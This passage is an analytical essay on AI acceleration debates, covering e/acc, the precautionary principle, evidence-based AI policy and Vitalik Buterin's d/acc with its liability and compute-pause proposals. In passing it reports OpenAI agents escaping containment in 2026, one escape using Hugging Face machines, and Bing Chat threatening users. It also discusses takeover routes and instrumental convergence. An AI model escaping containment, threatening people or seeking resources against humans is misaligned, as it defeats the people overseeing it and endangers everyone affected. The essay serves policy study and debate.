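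Part of the movement also disagrees with AI safety researchers about what would count as a loss. According to the notes, effective accelerationism has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and Verdon describes himself as a post-humanist who expects intelligence to move to non-biological forms to reach the stars. Andreessen, by contrast, calls his programme pro-human and insists that the machines work for us. Counting human lives can test Andreessen's argument but wouldn't settle the matter for Verdon.

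Accelerationists call their opponents "decels", a dismissive word for people who want to slow technology down. According to diyhpl.us, Verdon said that decels want this because a slower, more uniform society is easier to control. The label therefore implies a motive as well as a policy. It also covers both someone who wants a year of testing for one class of model and someone who wants less technology altogether.

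The 2022 notes never mention the precautionary principle. Andreessen raised it in the 2023 conversation. Bayeslord responded with a complaint about the burden of proof, saying that other people announce that progress might end the world, then leave the builder to solve the problem while insisting that no solution exists. The founders have also used the argument that delay means losing benefits. The episode notes for their debate on the podcast Moment of Zen include the line "Doomerism has an unpriced opportunity cost of upside".

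One commenter in the online discussion of *What is up with e/acc* writes that e/acc's supporters see slowing AI as equivalent to stalling penicillin, and infers that they must think a rogue AI so unlikely that the expected deaths are far fewer than the expected lives saved. That inference supplies the premise missing from Andreessen's argument, but it comes from an outsider, and the same thread contains the objection that many in e/acc care more about AI as humanity's successor. Another commenter, on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, rejects the precautionary principle in favour of a "proactionary" one but doesn't identify as e/acc. The movement may also be smaller than its fame suggests. In *What is up with e/acc*, the blogger worldspiritsockpuppet sees "very few notable" members apart from Verdon.

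### Quiggin's reply: medicines and menus

The economist John Quiggin answered the manifesto by interpreting the precautionary principle narrowly. He notes that people have read it as anything from "look before you leap" to an absurd ban on whatever might go wrong. He thinks the most sensible reading is that innovators in some fields bear the burden of proving in advance that their proposals will do no harm. Most people want that rule for new medicines, but hardly anyone wants it for new restaurant menus if the kitchen meets existing health standards.

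The claim about fire and all later progress fails if precaution applies only to selected fields, since the rest are unaffected. Quiggin gives no test for selecting those fields, but his examples suggest one: a bad dish does limited damage and diners soon notice it, while a bad drug can injure many people before anyone traces the cause. An accelerationist could reply that medicine is also the field where delay most obviously kills, because patients die waiting for drugs that regulators later approve. The public seems to accept precaution in medicine despite those deaths.

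Quiggin's historical example is the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA, the technique behind genetically modified crops. By his account, early precaution allowed research that established "fairly convincingly" that food from such crops was as safe as any other. The example supports a slightly different kind of precaution from the one he defends, because the scientists at Asilomar didn't require proof of safety before experiments could resume. They matched the level of containment to the estimated risk and learned from the experiments. Doing the same for AI would require reliable containment, and OpenAI's agents escaped from theirs twice in 2026.

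Quiggin doubts the apocalyptic scenarios about AI, but he has seen no clearly convincing argument that they can't happen. He would prefer to slow down, if possible, and understand the consequences "before they are irreversible". He therefore favours precaution without believing in the catastrophe, a position Andreessen doesn't allow for when he talks of demoralised people.

### Nuclear power and the record of false alarms

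The precautionary principle grew out of West German clean-air law. Andreessen is wrong to say it was devised to stop nuclear reactors, and he offers no evidence for the claim. Precaution might still have stopped nuclear power without being called the precautionary principle, and critics of precaution often point to the lack of new American plants after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

The decline began earlier. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), reports that American utilities had 191 nuclear plants planned or under construction in September 1974 and had already delayed 57 of them by a year or more. Fourteen months later they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine. Between 1975 and 1978 they ordered only 11 units. Hansen and Tickner mostly blame inflation, costly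 borrowing and weak growth in electricity demand, and to a lesser extent public opposition. Their figures don't show how much safety rules added to the cost of a plant, so a weaker form of Andreessen's claim could still be true.

Better evidence for the case against precaution comes from Japan. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut down all its nuclear stations and replaced them with fossil fuels, which raised electricity prices. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), treated the increase as an outside shock and found that people used less energy and that more of them died in very cold weather. In a 2020 research brief, Neidell and colleagues compared these deaths with the accident's toll, which they put at 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. They concluded that higher prices had probably killed more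 people than the accident within four years.

That conclusion depends on extrapolating their estimates to the whole of Japan. The comparison also omits any second accident that the shutdown might have prevented, and any deaths from the pollution that the extra fossil fuel caused. It attributes the evacuation deaths to the accident, although the evacuation was itself a precaution. Attributing them to precaution instead would strengthen the case against it, at least before subtracting the radiation deaths that the evacuation averted.

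The study is good evidence that a safety measure can cause deaths that nobody thinks to count. It is weaker evidence against the precautionary principle, because a total shutdown lasting years is hard to describe as the cost-effective measure that the Rio Declaration calls for. The title of the 2021 journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, no longer mentions the principle. People also already knew what electricity did for them in winter, whereas any estimate of the lives lost or saved by delaying a frontier AI model is a forecast.

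Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases in which someone alleged that regulators had acted on a risk that wasn't there, and found 88. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted and later science showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the suspected risk didn't exist. Four cases met both conditions. About a third of the 88 involved real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. In most of the rest, no regulator had acted, critics had looked at only one of several hazards, or a measure had reduced one risk and raised another.

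| Genuine false alarm | What US authorities did |
|---|---|
| Southern corn leaf blight, 1971 | Had farmers plant more corn |
| Swine flu, 1976 | Set out to vaccinate the whole population |
| Saccharin, 1977 | Required a warning label |
| Food irradiation | Were reluctant to allow it |

Only food irradiation fits Andreessen's picture of a useful new technology held back. The swine flu programme used a technology too eagerly and caused some deaths. The decision was not obviously foolish at the time, since the vaccine budget was $135 million and the 1957 pandemic had cost the United States $7 billion. On money alone, a 2% chance of a similar pandemic would have justified the spending if vaccination could prevent all the loss.

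Four out of 88 isn't the rate at which precautionary rules turn out to be mistaken, because the sample consists of critics' complaints, most of them from a handful of books, and nobody knows how many rules drew no complaint. The definition of a false alarm is a bigger problem, since it excludes cases with unclear evidence and so places the burden of proof on the critic. It also excludes rules against real but small risks, even if they caused far more deaths than they prevented, which is the error Andreessen cares about most. And no such list can include inventions that people abandoned because they expected a regulator to refuse them. Hansen and Tickner show that regulators seldom act on dangers later proved imaginary, but not that the precautions did more good than harm.

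### Should rules wait for evidence of harm?

Many people who wouldn't call delay murder still think that governments should wait for evidence of harm before imposing strict AI rules. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill to impose safety duties on developers of the largest models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes his view that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Newsom did accept some regulation, and a year later he signed SB 53, which includes a duty to publish a risk framework.

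The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a more basic objection. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), they call estimating the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence "not meaningful", because there is no past data to calibrate it against. They reject the precautionary principle and want policymakers to avoid commitments based on speculative estimates. They are probably right that nobody can calibrate such a number. But the principle exists for cases in which nobody knows the odds, and if the estimates mean nothing, they also can't show that the risk is small, which Andreessen's argument requires.

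A chartered engineer who blogs as prof serious (2026) makes the most practical case for waiting in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, published on 4 October. The essay accepts rules against failures that have "a credible technical basis" but opposes rules based on conjecture. It argues that such rules may stop the experiments that would reveal whether the danger is real, and so prolong the uncertainty used to justify them. They can also shape a young technology in ways that outlast the rules, and protect established companies from competitors. Prof serious would instead set up an observatory with access to data on how people use AI and to reports of incidents and near misses. It would report directly to bodies that can order changes to a system or restrict its use.

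Because prof serious wants near misses and test results to trigger action too, the plan doesn't require waiting for people to get hurt. The escapes at OpenAI would already qualify. The plan suits harms that start small and recur, but it is much less suited to a sudden and irreversible harm, because someone would have to intervene much faster than OpenAI did during the second escape.

Casper and colleagues make a different argument against waiting for more evidence. They argue that the available evidence is skewed, because companies decide what to disclose and researchers study what is easy to measure. After Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. They also compare today's calls for more evidence with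 those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, and note that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had industry affiliations that the article didn't disclose. The comparison is a reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but it can't show that they are wrong, because asking for more evidence about swine flu in 1976 would have been right.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Their main proposal is that governments start with process rules that bring evidence to light, which makes a lack of evidence a reason to regulate. They list 15 goals for such rules.

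This largely answers prof serious's worry about circularity, since a duty to document and report an experiment doesn't forbid it. The observatory would need such duties anyway, because companies hold most of the data. Process rules cause little delay, so even an accelerationist who wants AI as fast as possible would lose less from them than from a halt. But they only supply evidence, which may be as ambiguous as the result of Anthropic's 2025 biology trial. A regulator who received that result would still have to decide whether the company could continue.

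## Buterin's defensive acceleration as a middle path

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, agrees with Andreessen that delaying technology usually leads to deaths, but he treats superintelligent AI as an exception. He answered the manifesto six weeks later in *My techno-optimism*, published on 27 November 2023. The host of the 80,000 Hours podcast thought the essay might be the only thing that both Andreessen and an account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes had ever shared approvingly.

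### Why AI is the exception

Buterin starts from life expectancy, which rose so much over the past century that the world wars and the Spanish flu appear as dips on the chart. He concludes that even a decade's delay is extremely harmful, and he is uneasy about slowing a single sector because so many others depend on it. He also thinks the US Food and Drug Administration is far too ready to delay or block drugs. In his view, bioethicists too often give more weight to 20 deaths in a failed experiment than to 200,000 deaths from a delayed treatment.

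But Buterin thinks people have to direct progress. New technology often fixes problems that older technology caused, but only if people set out to fix them. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar power improved because worry about the climate attracted engineers and public money. E/acc's founders, by contrast, leave the direction of technology to markets.

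Fixing a problem afterwards also requires that some people survive it. Buterin argues that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would leave "many islands of civilization" to rebuild from, whereas a superintelligent AI that turned against people "may well leave no survivors". He thinks it might turn against them because of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would benefit from gathering resources and protecting itself. On this view, people are in the way because they occupy those resources and threaten the AI's safety. He calls the hypothesis speculative but says it has survived over a decade of scrutiny.

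Buterin also fears that AI could let a few hundred people, or even five, control a whole country, and that a regime with AI surveillance and robot armies might never fall. He therefore distrusts safety plans that give one trusted body control of advanced AI. In all nine polls he ran on social media, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay for everyone to a ten-year head start for a single body. This led him to wonder whether a ban on extremely advanced AI research might be more popular than licensing. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, points out that Buterin's followers tend to dislike centralized power anyway.

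Buterin's remedy is d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. It means speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, without giving more power to a central authority. He gives many examples, including:

- air filters and ventilation that remove viruses from buildings
- zero-knowledge proofs, a kind of cryptography with which someone can prove that they hold a country's passport without revealing who they are
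- Community Notes, a system on the social network X that favours corrections approved by users from across the political spectrum

The air filters are an example of how defence could replace control. Suppose each person with a new virus would infect three others. If filters halve that number, and enough people wear masks after a warning to cut the remainder by 40%, each infected person passes the virus to only 0.9 others on average, so the outbreak dies out. No one has to prove that a laboratory is safe or order a lockdown, and the filters work equally well against a natural virus and one designed by an AI.

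For superintelligence, Buterin proposes building AI tools instead of independent agents, then connecting them ever more closely to human brains. He admits that the later stages, which may include uploading minds to computers, "get weird".

### Liability and a pause button

Critics in AI safety replied that this programme would work if people had half a century, but that superintelligence might be only six years away, so someone would also have to slow down the dangerous technologies. Buterin found this the most compelling argument against his essay, which had offered little more than "vague appeals" not to build risky forms of superintelligence. In *d/acc: one year later*, published on 5 January 2025, he considers what regulation he would support if the risk were high and superintelligence possibly five years away.

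Buterin is wary of rules that fit only current conditions. California's SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a model comparable to the best for about $6 million. Governments also tend to exempt their own militaries from AI rules, and he considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

Buterin's preferred form of regulation is liability, which depends on the damage done and not on the type of model. He would start with users, because they decide what an AI does and, if they could be sued, would want products that stay under their control. Since many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, he would also consider deployers, the companies that offer AI as a service, and developers. He also suggests including the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks to do catastrophic harm. If OpenAI's agents had used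 Hugging Face's machines to cause a catastrophe in July 2026, Hugging Face could have been liable too. This would give everyone with powerful computers or a biology laboratory a strong reason to secure them, though it seems harsh on a victim of hacking.

If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the capacity to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one to two years at a critical time. In one design, industrial AI hardware contains a chip that lets it run only if three international bodies sign a permission each week. The same signatures work for every device, so the bodies can't exempt an army or a favoured company. The scheme excludes consumer hardware.

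Buterin calls both measures "temporary stopgaps", because whatever takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. The defensive technologies would have to be ready by then.

In December 2025, Buterin applied this reasoning to a proposed national moratorium on building data centres, which US senator Bernie Sanders had endorsed (Davidson, *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*, 2025). Buterin replied that preparing to cut computing power by 90–99% at a critical moment would be more effective than just slowing down immediately, and he wanted rules to distinguish between enormous clusters and consumer hardware (ChainCatcher, *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction*, 2025). He also thought limits on the largest clusters could slow AI more safely without holding back smaller projects (Basu, *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back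 On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI*).

A pause button has an advantage over a moratorium, which delays AI's benefits from the first day. But the button would take time to install, because the chips already in data centres don't have it. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year, no old chips are retired, and every new chip has the button. It could then stop half of all computing power after one year, 90% after 3.3 years and 99% after 6.6 years. If superintelligence is five years away, governments have less than two years to agree on the scheme and get the chips into production, even for a 90% cut. A moratorium needs no new hardware, though a national one may only move construction abroad.

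### How precautionary is d/acc?

Buterin doesn't use the term "precautionary principle" in either essay, but his reasoning about AI is close to the Rio version, except that the Rio version is restricted to the environment. He is worried about an irreversible harm, he doesn't think he should wait just because the threat is speculative, and he looks for measures that cost little. He argues that d/acc is worth pursuing even if concerns about AI "turn out to be largely unfounded". Cleaner indoor air, for instance, would prevent disease whether or not an AI ever designs a virus. Measures with enough benefits of this kind can be justified without knowing the probability of catastrophe.

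Buterin supports democratic control, as the Wingspread Statement does, but he doesn't adopt its burden of proof. Under d/acc, developers don't have to show that a system is safe before they build it. Liability normally requires the person who sues to prove that the defendant caused the damage, so the burden falls on the victim after the harm has occurred. This can work when a company can pay for the damage. It works badly for the kind of catastrophe that led Buterin to treat AI as an exception, because a company can't lose more than it owns and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction.

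The pause is closer to the Wingspread statement. Buterin would use it if there were "warning signs" that near-superintelligent AI was starting to risk catastrophic damage, which makes it a kind of global if-then commitment. People who want a pause would have to point to such signs. But the chips would stop unless their signatures were renewed each week. If all three bodies have to sign, any one of them could halt the world's AI clusters by refusing, even if it were merely unsure whether they were safe. Buterin presumably expects the bodies to sign routinely until an emergency, though a cautious body could demand proof of safety every week. This would centralise a great deal of power, which his programme is meant to avoid.

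### Should AI be slowed down? The debate with Verdon

Buterin debated e/acc co-founder Guillaume Verdon on a podcast from Andreessen's venture firm, a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (25 March 2026). They spent about eight minutes on whether to slow AI down.

According to a short report by Coinlive, Buterin said he wasn't against artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, but thought it would be safer to reach it in eight years than in four. He considered a four-year delay worthwhile but a four-hundred-year delay unacceptable.

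This is his best point because it shifts the argument to how long a delay should last. Even if AGI would end all death on arrival, a four-year delay would save lives on balance if it cut the chance of extinction by more than three percentage points, four times the threshold for a one-year delay. Buterin's 2023 essay cites a survey in which AI researchers put that chance at 5–10% on average, so the four years would have to remove between 30% and 60% of the danger. That is a large reduction to expect, but not an absurd one. On the same assumptions, 24 billion people would die during a 400-year delay, three times as many as in an extinction today. These figures exclude everyone who would be born later if humanity survived, and counting them would justify much longer delays.

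Verdon's side of the debate is harder to establish because *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI’s Power Monopoly?* mixes it with general e/acc arguments. It attributes to him the view that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than regulation can concentrate it. It also gives the e/acc argument that slowing down to build safeguards could let less scrupulous actors pull ahead.

The worry about less scrupulous actors is the stronger of these arguments, and Buterin largely accepts it. He wrote in 2025 that holding back is unstable unless the world is totalitarian, because whoever cheats most gets ahead. In the debate, he doubted whether humanity can choose the eight-year path. His pause button is meant to avoid this problem by stopping everyone at once, but countries would first have to agree to install it.

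The claim that competition spreads power is less convincing. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, which few organisations can afford. Buterin's experience at Ethereum also counts against the claim. The share of the network running Prysm, Ethereum's dominant software, fell from over 70% to under 45% only because people deliberately worked to reduce it. He expects a balance between superintelligent AIs to be even less stable, since the strongest could improve itself and pull ahead of the others.

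### Can defence keep up, and who will build it?

The success stories in Buterin's first essay are a poor guide to superintelligence. London's air became clean after decades of visible smog, and countries agreed to protect the ozone layer after scientists had found the damage. People could not correct a superintelligence's first failure in the same way if it killed everyone.

Buterin wants to block the likely routes to an AI takeover in advance. An AI might hack computers, create a plague or manipulate people, so he wants better defences against all three. These would help against an AI with modest advantages, and might delay a stronger one long enough for people to notice and use the pause button, but they would help much less against an AI that found another route. By Buterin's own account, defence only buys time, because people with ordinary tools couldn't keep up with a machine that thinks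 a thousand times faster. He therefore wants humans to merge with AI.

Nielsen raises the related problem of "recipes for ruin", his term for technologies that could destroy civilization and would be trivial to make if anyone knew how. He thinks the only sensible way to govern them is to avoid discovering them, and d/acc has no method for that. A defender of d/acc could reply that keeping everyone ignorant would require the surveillance and central control that Buterin fears. Nobody knows whether such recipes exist, but if they do, d/acc may fail even if everyone follows it.

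Defensive technologies are also hard to distinguish from offensive ones. Nielsen notes that many countries with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive, and that most technologies have both uses. An AI that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or break into someone else's system. Buterin concedes that any classification will be imperfect, but replies that "freedom" also has unclear boundaries and remains a useful principle. An imperfect classification is good enough for deciding what to fund, because an air filter is plainly more defensive than a missile, but not for deciding which AI models to build, since the most capable general models will be good at both defence and attack.

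Even where the classification is clear, builders may have no reason to follow it. Safety is a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they pay, so markets supply too little of it. Nielsen's example is the Covid vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created. He thinks the world would have been better off in the long run if the companies had made ten times the profit. His main question about the 2023 essay was how Buterin proposed to change the market, since appealing to engineers' values probably wouldn't be enough.

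Buterin's later answer includes liability and new ways of funding public goods. In his "deep funding" scheme, jurors answer narrow questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and AI models extend their judgements to the comparisons jurors have no time to make. He avoids broader questions because people answer them badly. In one well-known study, people offered about $80 whether it would save 2,000 birds or 200,000. The scheme could direct money to neglected defensive work, if someone provides the money. But it gives a company racing to build superintelligence no reason to stop. Any restraint would have to come from liability or the pause button, and both need governments to act.
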